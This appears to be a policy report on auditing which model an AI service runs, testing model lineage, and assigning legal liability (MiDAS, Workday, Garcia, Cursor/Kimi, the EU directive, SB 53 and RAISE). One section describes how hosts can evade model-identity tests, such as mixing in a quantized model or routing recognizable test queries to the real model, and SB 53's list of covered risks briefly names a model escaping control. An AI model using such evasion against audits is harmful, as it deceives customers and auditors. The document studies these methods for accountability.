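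To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles the answers into two new sets and recalculates. Two of the three ways to divide four answers into pairs give an MMD of 1, so this result is no evidence of a difference. With hundreds of answers, the auditor can detect a real difference because hardly any shuffle produces an MMD as large as the original.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it typically detected quantized or watermarked models in about 77% of trials. More than half the time, it also detected a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

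"Model Equality Testing" (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports tests of 31 services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models, in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The false-alarm rate was 1%, so chance would account for fewer than one of these. Every Perplexity service failed, and every service from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. Liang is a cofounder of Together, although the researchers say they didn't share the work with any of the companies before publication.

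A failure doesn't necessarily mean a host swapped the model. For example, Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference copy's, which a different sampling setting could explain.

### Newer tests

Later tests need fewer queries, and some are harder for a host to recognize. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the auditor sends each question to the service only once. The auditor then ranks the service's answer among many answers from their own copy of the model, by how predictable the words are under that copy. If the service runs the same model, its answers should fall evenly across the ranking. The auditor can use ordinary questions, so the host can't easily tell which customer is testing it. But the auditor needs a copy of the model, so the test can't be used on closed models such as Claude.

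In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by taking reference answers for closed models from the developer's own service. They ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. An audit puts five such questions to a reseller 50 times each, for an estimated 0.3 to 4.8 cents across the four models they priced. For those four models, more than 99.5% of the test's decisions were correct when it had to tell the advertised model from 15 others.

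They can also estimate how often a reseller substitutes a cheaper model. Suppose the advertised model answers 7 in 60% of its replies and the cheaper one answers 7 in 20%. If the reseller's service answers 7 in 50% of replies, about a quarter of the requests went to the cheaper model, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. The full calculation uses every answer to all five questions. Miao and colleagues have tested this method only in simulations, which assume that the reseller substitutes at random.

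Other researchers watch one service for changes over time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token and record the probability the model gave it, which some services report. They can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead uses prompts for which two answers are about equally likely, because a slight change to the model will make one of them more likely. Daily checks of 53 services over 23 days found lasting changes in eight. In November 2026, *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* extended audits to the amount of reasoning a customer has bought.

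### Resellers under test

Unofficial resellers give customers the most reason to run such tests. They sell access to leading models at a discount, or in countries where the developers don't sell, and rarely disclose where their answers come from. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 of these services, which appeared in 187 research papers. If a reseller had swapped the model, the papers that used that reseller would have attributed their results to the wrong model.

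Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprinting tool to test eight models at each of three resellers. The tool sends a model chosen questions and matches the answers against a library of known models. For 11 of the 24 services, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" gave answers most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

To measure the error rates, the researchers set up six services of their own, three honest and three dishonest. The fingerprinting tool wrongly flagged an honest service in 3% of trials and missed a substitution in 5%. The MMD test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. Errors at these rates probably don't explain most of the 11 mismatches, although six services is a small trial.

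Two of the mismatches, however, pointed to a larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to do this, so the tool may have been wrong, or the reseller may have been careless.

A match also doesn't guarantee that a reseller's service performs as well as the original. The tool identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but their services answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own. A hospital that relied on the match would have had a dangerously inaccurate service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish why the resellers' accuracy was lower. The resellers may have altered the instructions or settings, or the fingerprint may have missed a substitution.

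### How a host can avoid detection

Cai and colleagues tried several ways to hide which model was running. The simplest was a system prompt identifying other companies' models as Llama, which made asking a model for its name much less reliable. Quantization was also hard to detect. Software trained to recognize a model's writing style did no better than guessing at distinguishing full-precision models from quantized ones. Standard exams helped little, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test and its quantized copy scored 77.8%.

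Mixing models is another effective way to cheat. When Cai and colleagues used a quantized model for a random fifth of the answers, the MMD test flagged the mixture about as rarely as it would flag an honest host. A host could also try to recognize test questions and send only those to the advertised model. Miao and colleagues' method is vulnerable to this because a customer who asks for a random number 50 times is easy to spot.

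Honest hosts can also fail tests of which model they are running. Cai and colleagues turned randomness off and sent 100 prompts to various commercial services and to their own copies of the models, but never got exactly the same text from both. They attributed this to differences in hardware and software. Miao and colleagues found that even small changes to the system prompt or settings can make a service fail when the model is unchanged.

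Cai and colleagues found that token probabilities gave the strongest evidence of any software method, but a host can stop reporting them. The team concluded that no software test reliably catches a host determined to cheat, and that hardware attestation could if hosts offered it. Newer tests make casual cheating riskier but haven't overturned this conclusion.

### Whether one model descends from another

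A company that builds on someone else's model usually trains it further, so the product's answers will differ from the original's. An outsider then has to find out whether the product's model was derived from the original. The best method depends on whether the outsider has the weights.

A tester can look for unusually high agreement between a suspect model and the model it may derive from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends both models the same random prompts and measures how often they choose the same next token. Because unrelated models also agree sometimes, the test compares the suspect with a set of control models too. The tester infers that the suspect derives from its supposed parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more often than with any control.

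Suppose the fraud tool's model agrees with the suspected parent on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 900. The agreement rates (μ) are then 0.5 and 0.3. The gap between them is about 16 times its standard error, which is too large to be due to chance.

The researchers tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test was right about 90–95% of the descents it reported and found 80–90% of all the real ones. More prompts helped it find more descendants but also produced more false positives, because it began to pick up faint similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. When the researchers used only four random controls on their more varied collection, fewer than one in ten reported descents were real.

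A tester who knows the field can choose better controls than that. But the largest of these models had only 4 billion weights, and the researchers assumed that nobody had altered a model to evade the test. *Stemma* (2026) makes the same assumption. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious and returns a set of likely parents at a stated level of confidence.

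Similar answers can also come from similar training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that two independently trained models can behave more alike than a parent and its descendant. The paper's test relies on models memorizing best the text they were trained on last. If the original developer shuffled its training text at random, a descendant should predict the later passages better than the earlier ones, but an unrelated model should not.

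One study tested more than 40 fine-tuned models for a pattern reflecting the order in which the developer used its training text. For all but six, the probability of seeing such a strong pattern by chance was about one in 100 million or less. This is much better evidence for a lawsuit than a test whose accusations are wrong 5–10% of the time. But the tester needs a record of that order, so an outside investigator would usually need the developer's help.

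Comparing the weights of two models can give nearly conclusive evidence that they are related. A model contains many small computing elements called *hidden units*. Training starts from random numbers, which influence the job each unit ends up doing, so the first unit in one model has no special connection to the first unit in a separately trained one. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the matches fall in the original order. With five units, a perfect match has a 1 in 120 chance of happening by coincidence. Real models have thousands of units in each layer, so the probability that unrelated models would match as closely as related ones do is practically zero.

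The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The related models included one built from Llama 2 and trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

Someone could defeat this test by shuffling the units without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test, which compares two parts of each layer that a cheat would have to shuffle in the same way. It still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch, and they used it to identify which layers of a larger Llama model Meta had reused in a smaller one. Neither test is meant to catch a company that trains a new model to imitate another model's answers, because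 the researchers count any model with its own random starting weights as independent.

### Cursor and Kimi

On March 19, 2026, Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built from another company's model. Users discovered its origin without statistical analysis. According to Intelligibberish's *Cursor's Composer 2 Beats Claude on Coding* (2026), a developer named Fynn ran Cursor through a program that displays an application's network traffic and saw the model's identifier in plain text.

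*Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* gives the identifier as "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Anysphere is the company behind Cursor, and Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Kimi employees who had examined Cursor's model.

Cursor soon confirmed the connection, which the identifier alone could not prove because a host can call a model anything it likes. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). If so, Cursor's added training used about three times as much computation as the base model's training. The European Commission's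 guidelines treat a modifier as a provider at one-third of the original model's training computation, far below that amount. Cofounder Aman Sanger acknowledged that Cursor should have named the base model from the start.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under "an authorized commercial partnership".

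Kimi's licence lets companies build commercial products on the model but requires the largest ones to give credit. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) puts the threshold at 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, above which a product must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its interface. Cursor's interface showed only "Composer 2". Moonshot's statement suggests that Cursor had permission to use the model, but doesn't say whether the partnership waived the display rule. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 again for Composer 2.5, which it released in May.

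Intelligibberish wrongly took the identifier to mean that Cursor was sending requests to Moonshot's servers. Moonshot's statement contradicts this, and the identifier points to an account in Anysphere's name. Moonshot had trained the base model but, by its own account, wasn't hosting the product, so an investigator looking for users' prompts would have wasted time there. Fireworks was the host, and Cursor had done the later training and built the product.

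### Testing the fraud tool

The benefits agency could run a similar test on its fraud tool if the vendor let it submit invented claims. The agency has no reference copy of the vendor's fine-tuned model, but it could use the tool's earlier answers instead. If it had saved several hundred of the tool's written reasons in January and compared them with new ones each week, it would probably have noticed a change in February, before wrongful suspensions tripled in March.

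It would not have known what had changed, because the vendor replaced the model and added the instruction about employment gaps in the same month, and either change could have altered the answers. Miao and colleagues stress that outsiders can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the service has a new model or some other change, such as a new prompt or a search tool.

If the vendor also gave an auditor direct access to its fine-tuned model, a lineage test could confirm the replacement by showing that the model descended from the developer's new base model. The test wouldn't show who was operating the tool, because the same weights produce much the same answers no matter whose machines they run on. It also wouldn't show who had written the instruction, so the agency would still need the vendor's records to find out who had changed the prompt.

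## How courts assign liability among developer, vendor and agency

Even when investigators know which organization wrote a prompt or supplied a model, a court may hold a different one liable. The result depends on which law the injured person sues under, whom that law lets them sue, and what they can prove. Some laws make liability depend partly on control, but what counts as control varies among them.

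### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud, decide cases and collect penalties. Over the next two years it accused about 40,000 people of fraud, a figure the state has acknowledged, according to the AI Incident Database. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes all 40,000 as wrongly accused, but the state did not review all of their cases. The plaintiffs alleged that the Michigan Auditor General found no fraud in more than 93% of 22,427 automated decisions, which amounts to nearly 21,000 mistakes, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions*.

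MiDAS followed fixed rules called *logic trees* and was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by Fast Enterprises LLC*. But an agency and several vendors had divided the work much as they would for an AI system.

One rule, *income spreading*, produced many false accusations. Suppose someone collected benefits in January and earned $1,300 in a new job in March. MiDAS would divide the $1,300 by the 13 weeks of the quarter and treat the person as having earned $100 in every week of January. It would then send a questionnaire and classify anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post, as having committed fraud. It charged one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, $7,095 for benefits she had received, plus a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380.

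Cahoo and others sued three companies and a number of agency employees in 2017.

| Company | What it agreed to do | Who else had a say |
|---|---|---|
| FAST Enterprises | Adapt its commercial software to run almost all of MiDAS, train staff and prepare letter templates | The agency supplied the logic trees |
| SAS Institute | Build separate fraud-detection software that fed its analysis into MiDAS | The state supplied the data |
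| CSG Government Solutions | Advise on fraud policy, help write the specification and manage the project | The agency could reject its advice, and sometimes did |

The plaintiffs relied on Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while acting with a state's authority. They said they had lost property without proper notice or a hearing. By 2020, SAS was no longer a defendant. FAST and CSG argued that they had only supplied services to an agency that made all the decisions.

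The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan first had to decide whether the two private companies could count as acting for the state. Its 2022 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* held that they could. Their employees worked alongside the agency's, used state email addresses and answered informally to a state manager. FAST's staff continually sought the agency's approval. A vendor would normally cite such supervision to show that someone else was in control, but here it helped the plaintiffs show that FAST was part of the state's operation.

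The companies also argued that they hadn't caused the harm, because a private company must have "some control over state officials' decision" to be legally responsible. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected this argument in its 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The court asked whether the harm would have happened without the company's work and whether the company could have foreseen it. Under that test, an adviser can be liable for advice even if someone else had the final authority to accept it.

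CSG had advised the agency to use income spreading and to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. The specification that CSG helped write also called for decisions without staff involvement. In CSG's favour, it had separately suggested that an examiner review each decision the system recommended and that the agency make its questionnaire clearer, but the agency did neither.

The judge found FAST's position stronger because it may have had only "minimal control" over the agency's policies. The agency had also treated silence as fraud before it hired FAST. But FAST had built the system and promised that it would comply with the law, so the judge left the question for a jury. Finally, FAST argued that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith, but the judge said this defence protects people who rely on the law as it stands, and Michigan law already required the agency's representatives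 to examine claims.

The plaintiffs said they hadn't seen the questionnaires, so FAST argued that any bad wording couldn't have hurt them. But log entries in Cahoo's file showed that someone had checked her online account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud decision. The entries didn't show who had looked or what they had read, which was another reason to hold a trial.

### What the appeals court decided

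The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, ruled in the case in 2019 and 2023 but did not decide either time whether the vendors were liable.

Agency officials brought the appeal that led to the 2019 decision, although the case is named for SAS (Midpage, 2019). They claimed *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. According to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the court denied them immunity on the claim about notice and hearings but rejected the plaintiffs' other constitutional claims. The officials had tried to blame the software, and the judges answered that MiDAS "did not create itself". In 2021 the district judge quoted this passage against FAST, inserting the company's name in brackets. The reasoning fits a company that built the system at least as well as it fits the officials, but the appeals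 court had not applied it to FAST.

In 2023 the Sixth Circuit granted immunity to the last two officials, former agency director Sharon Moffet-Massey and policy head Stephen Geskey. By then the district judge had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and only four plaintiffs remained. Evidence showed that the agency had sent each of them notices, with a right to appeal, months or years before it took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate. The opinion, available on FindLaw, calls MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy". The dissenting judge called the two officials "the masters of the entire MiDAS program" and would have let a jury hear the case against them.

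The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending at that point, although the companies said they'd had no final say. The two officials were out of the case, including the one who had ordered the automatic decisions switched off in 2015. Private companies don't get qualified immunity, even when they act for a state. The immunity rules therefore determined which defendants remained, more than anyone's degree of control did.

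The state could not be sued for damages in this federal case. In 2018, FAST, SAS and CSG argued that the case couldn't continue without the state, because the state controlled the system, but the district judge disagreed. In a separate case in Michigan's courts, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state agreed to pay $20 million. The State of Michigan (2023) announced the agreement in October 2022, and the court gave final approval in January 2024. Carr puts the number of recipients at about 3,000, which would make the average payment about $6,700 before any legal fees. But the lawyers listed about 8,100 people they believed were eligible, which would lower the average to about $2,500.

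### The software vendor as the employer's agent

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that the software discriminated against them. US employment law mostly regulates employers, and Workday wasn't the employer for any of the jobs, so the applicants needed another basis for applying the law to Workday.

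On July 12, 2024, the court hearing a discrimination case over Workday's AI hiring tool rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the claim that it was the employers' *agent*, the law firm Seyfarth reports. An agent acts on someone else's behalf, and the federal discrimination laws count an employer's agents as employers. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Workday's customers had plausibly delegated a traditional part of hiring to it by having it reject some candidates and advance others.

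Whether a software maker takes part in hiring depends on what its software does. A spreadsheet that removes applicants without a driving licence applies a rule the employer chose, and few people would say the spreadsheet's maker took part in hiring. A tool that ranks applicants by criteria the employer never sees is much closer to a recruiter. If the employer then rejects everyone with a low rank, it has delegated the screening, even if its contract calls the ranking advice.

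The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported the agency theory. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the court was concerned about loopholes in liability. An employer could say that it hadn't known how the software selected applicants, while the vendor could say that it had never hired anyone.

In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin extended the reasoning to California's employment law. Workday argued that its liability as an agent depended on its customers' liability. Lin held that under California law Workday is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). The applicants allege that Workday "designed, developed, maintained, and controlled" its tools from its headquarters in California. Lin relied on these allegations to decide that California's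 law could apply even to applicants living elsewhere.

The applicants also argued that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff. Lin dismissed that theory because the court had not given them permission to add it.

No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The surviving claims are for *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice screens out a protected group disproportionately, even if nobody intended it to. On May 16, 2025, the court preliminarily allowed other applicants to join the age claim (Maynard Nexsen). Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, and cited two appeals courts that agree (HR Dive). If Workday wins that argument, applicants could lose the federal age claim without any court deciding who controlled the software.

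The vendor of the fraud tool could face a similar argument if caseworkers suspended payments whenever a score passed 80, because the agency would in effect have delegated the decision. But laws on public benefits don't necessarily treat agents as employment law does, so *Mobley* would be an analogy at most.

### Google as a component maker

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of when a company further up the supply chain is liable for someone else's product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, the company's app. Both founders were former Google engineers.

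Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology and expertise to the app's underlying model. Google denied designing or managing any part of the app.

Under US product law, a component maker is generally not liable for a defective product that someone else builds with its component. For example, a company that sells sound steel isn't generally liable for a ladder that someone else designed badly. The two main exceptions are when the component itself was defective and caused the harm, and when the maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective.

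In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the component claim against Google go forward. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. At that stage she had to assume Garcia's factual allegations were true, so she did not decide whether Google had participated as Garcia described.

In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. They did not publish the terms, and no jury decided what Google had contributed.

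The component rule would probably protect the developer in the benefits case if its base model was sound and it had only sold the vendor access. The developer could lose that protection if it had sent engineers to help choose the case files for fine-tuning. The rule therefore usually follows the view that those who shape a system share control of it, but it requires more involvement than just training the model.

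### The EU's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines control. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Software counts as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

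A product is within the *manufacturer's control* in either of two situations:

- The manufacturer adds a component, supplies an update or modifies the product, or authorizes or consents to someone else doing so.
- The manufacturer is able to supply software updates or upgrades, itself or through someone else.

The EU's Product Liability Directive has two tests for whether a manufacturer controls a product. The first depends on what the manufacturer does or permits, and the second only on whether it is technically able to supply updates. Manufacturers of ordinary goods can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. A software manufacturer loses this defence if the defect came from an update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. But the Directive's explanatory recitals say that a manufacturer shouldn't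 be liable when the owner fails to install a safety update it was given. Similarly, the developer of a model such as Claude may be able to offer a safer version without being able to make a customer replace the copy it is running.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service becomes its manufacturer. Product safety rules determine which modifications are substantial. Where they set no threshold, the change must both alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. The test is close to the one in Article 25 of the AI Act, but here the modifier takes on liability to injured people as well as regulatory duties.

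A substantial modification can also affect whether the new law applies. If the vendor first sold the fraud tool in 2025 and substantially modified it in February 2027, a claimant could argue that it does, because under the recitals the modified product counts as put on the market when the change was made.

Suppose the benefits agency is in an EU country and its vendor supplies the tool after the starting date. A claimant loses €4,000 in wrongly suspended payments and develops a depressive illness, which costs €8,000 in treatment and €32,000 in lost earnings. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data that isn't used only for work. The claimant could therefore seek €40,000 under it for the illness, but would need another law to recover the €4,000 in suspended payments, because the Directive doesn't cover purely financial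 loss.

The claimant would also have to persuade a court that the tool was defective, meaning it didn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. That isn't obvious for software whose immediate effect is to stop a payment. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that courts must take account of reasonably foreseeable use and of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A lawyer could argue that illness is a foreseeable result of mistakenly stopping a family's income, but a court might decide that product law was never meant to cover bad administrative decisions.

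If the court accepted the claim, the four organizations would be in different positions.

| Organization | Position under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Vendor | Manufacturer of the tool, and liable if the tool was defective |
| Developer | Manufacturer of a component, and liable only if the model was defective and made the tool defective |
| Cloud company | Liable on the same terms as the developer if its service counts as a component |
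| Agency | A user, and normally outside the Directive |

The vendor changed the prompt and repeated the fine-tuning itself, so both changes were within its control. It couldn't defend itself by showing that the tool had worked well when the agency bought it. The developer could escape liability if the problem came from the vendor's design and the base model was sound. The agency would be treated as a manufacturer only if it substantially modified the tool by connecting the wage database without the vendor's authorization or consent.

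### Evidence and joint liability

Claimants could get much better evidence under the Directive than under the AI Act, which gives them no general right to see logs. A claimant who shows that their claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

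The court must presume that the tool was defective if the vendor refuses, if the tool obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If the claimant proves that the tool was defective and that the harm is typical of such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the harm. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

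Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. This may matter most when the old model or the logs no longer exist, since the defendant can't disclose them. But the claimant would still need evidence that a defect is likely, such as the sudden rise in wrongful suspensions in March.

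If the court finds both the vendor and the developer liable, each owes the full €40,000, although the claimant can collect it only once. If the vendor pays and national law puts its share at 75%, it can recover €10,000 from the developer. If the vendor is bankrupt, the developer must pay all €40,000. An indemnity can change which company bears the cost in the end, but no contract can limit what the claimant is owed.

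The caseworkers' failure to read the reasons wouldn't reduce the award either. A manufacturer remains fully liable when its defective product and a third party's conduct together cause the damage, though it may be able to seek a contribution from the third party. The vendor would therefore have to pay the claimant first and then seek any contribution from the agency.

### Two cases against developers

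In the UK, Labour MP Jess Asato has sued xAI over sexualized images that Grok users made of her in January 2026. *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that users prompted Grok to show Asato in a bikini and made an explicit video depicting preparations for a sexual assault. People shared and discussed the images on X and used them to make more.

Asato filed the claim at the High Court in England on June 3. She alleges misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law, and wants damages, an acknowledgement that what happened was unlawful, and an order requiring xAI to comply with UK law. She argues that xAI is responsible even though other people wrote the prompts, because it should have put safeguards in place first.

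Stanciuc calls the case the first high-profile UK test of whether a developer is directly liable for what its tool generates. The court will probably face the same question as Canada's privacy commissioner, who judged Grok as a service rather than asking who had requested each image. The Canadian finding doesn't bind an English court.

California filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* on November 16, 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models and agents, including an incident in July that affected Hugging Face. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety.

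No court has ruled on these allegations, which were filed less than three weeks ago. They depend much less on what a customer did than Asato's claim does. A company that tests its own model on its own systems can usually change, monitor and stop it, so it would have trouble blaming a vendor or a user. The harder questions would be which precautions were adequate and what OpenAI knew beforehand. If the harm came through software or accounts belonging to others, OpenAI might still dispute how much it could have prevented.

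### Who should pay first

Some people would hold the most easily identified party liable and let it recover the money from others. For a benefits claimant, that party is the agency, whose name is on the letter. The claimant then doesn't have to find out who fine-tuned a model or which cloud it ran on. Unlike the claimant, the agency also chose the vendor and can demand logs, tests and an indemnity before it signs a contract.

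The Michigan litigation shows why this is attractive. Cahoo sued in 2017, and six years later courts had issued more than a dozen written opinions in the federal case, but the vendors had not gone to trial. Much of the effort went into deciding which parties had been closely enough connected to each other. For a €40,000 claim, experts could easily charge more than that to divide the blame.

The objection is that the visible party may be unable to prevent the harm. A small town that buys a fraud tool can't retrain the model and may have no bargaining power to obtain an indemnity. If the town pays for every mistake, the vendor has less reason to spend money on testing. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability for organizations that use AI agents could deter them from using agents, unless they have practical ways to manage and insure the risk. But the paper also argues that such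 organizations can't excuse themselves by saying an agent was unpredictable, because publicized incidents have made that unpredictability foreseeable.

Apportioning liability by control addresses the objection by putting more of the cost on whoever could have fixed the problem. If the vendor could have prevented the March suspensions with cheap tests, it should bear much of the loss. But somebody has to prove how much control each party had, and the parties with the most control usually hold the evidence. A claimant who must prove each share separately could lose part of the award because one company kept poor logs. There may also be no single correct way to divide the loss, as the interaction between the new model and the new prompt showed.

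A court can combine the two approaches by letting the claimant collect full damages from any liable party and leaving the parties to argue about control among themselves. The EU has chosen this for manufacturers but has left out the agency, the party a benefits claimant can identify most easily. Including the agency would give claimants a defendant they could find and give the agency a reason to insist on better records from its vendor.

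Joint liability can be unfair to the companies. A developer that was 10% to blame might pay the whole award because the vendor has gone bankrupt, and large developers will tend to be the ones with money left. That risk may lead them to charge small vendors more or refuse to supply them. But when one responsible company can't pay, either another covers its share or the claimant loses that part of the award, and the claimant had no say in how any of them built the system.

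## Which company answers for a frontier model

Courts decide who pays after harm has happened. Some lawmakers worry that *frontier models*, the most capable models of their time, could cause harm too large for any company to repay, so they try to name a responsible company in advance. California and New York both chose the company that trains the model.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers the risk of catastrophes in which a frontier model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the kinds of model behaviour covered: expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and escape from the control of the developer or user. The March suspensions would fall far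 outside this law, no matter how many families lost payments.

### The two definitions

California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

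| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| Does later fine-tuning count? | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier developer | Whoever trained the model, or began to, and used or intends to use that much computation | Whoever has trained a frontier model |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates | Same |
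| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The computation threshold is about 16 times the computation used to train the fraud tool's base model. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents, among other duties, but only a large one must publish and follow a full plan for managing catastrophic risk. New York originally defined large developers by computation too. Its amendments switched to California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

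A company's affiliates include its parent, its subsidiaries and any company under the same ownership. A laboratory with 40 staff and almost no sales is therefore a large frontier developer if its parent has enough revenue. Likewise, X Corp.'s advertising revenue counts towards xAI's total as long as the two are sister companies.

### When two companies cross the threshold together

Suppose Alder trains a general-purpose model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, stopping just below the threshold. It sells a copy of the weights to Birch, an unrelated company, which trains the model with another 2 × 10²⁵ operations, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, and releases it. Each company has more than $500 million in revenue.

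Birch's product appears to be a frontier model under California law. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that the computing threshold covers the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. But the definition of a frontier developer also depends on how much computation "the person" used, and neither company used 10²⁶ operations on its own. Under a literal reading, there is a frontier model but no frontier developer, so nobody has to report an incident or publish a safety plan.

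A regulator could say that Birch used Alder's computation when it built on Alder's weights. This reading would serve the law's purpose, since the public faces the same model whether one company or two trained it. But the narrower reading fits the law's wording better. The law counts modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which seems meant to stop one company from splitting its own training into two runs, each below the threshold. Alder is unlikely to be responsible under either reading, because it never trained a frontier model and had no say in what Birch did.

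New York's definition points more directly to Birch. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, so Birch qualifies if fine-tuning counts as training. But on that reading, a dental clinic that fine-tuned a frontier model on 500 appointment letters would also be a frontier developer, which New York's legislature can't have intended. Since the amendments were supposed to align the two laws, a court might well read California's limit into New York's.

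The gap would be odder if Alder and Birch had the same parent, because California's definition would then add their revenues together but has no matching rule for their computation. A group could try to avoid the law by having one subsidiary do the first nine-tenths of the training and another do the rest. A judge would probably recognize this as evasion, particularly if internal emails showed that the group had planned it.

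Birch also can't tell whether the total exceeds 10²⁶ unless Alder discloses its own figure.

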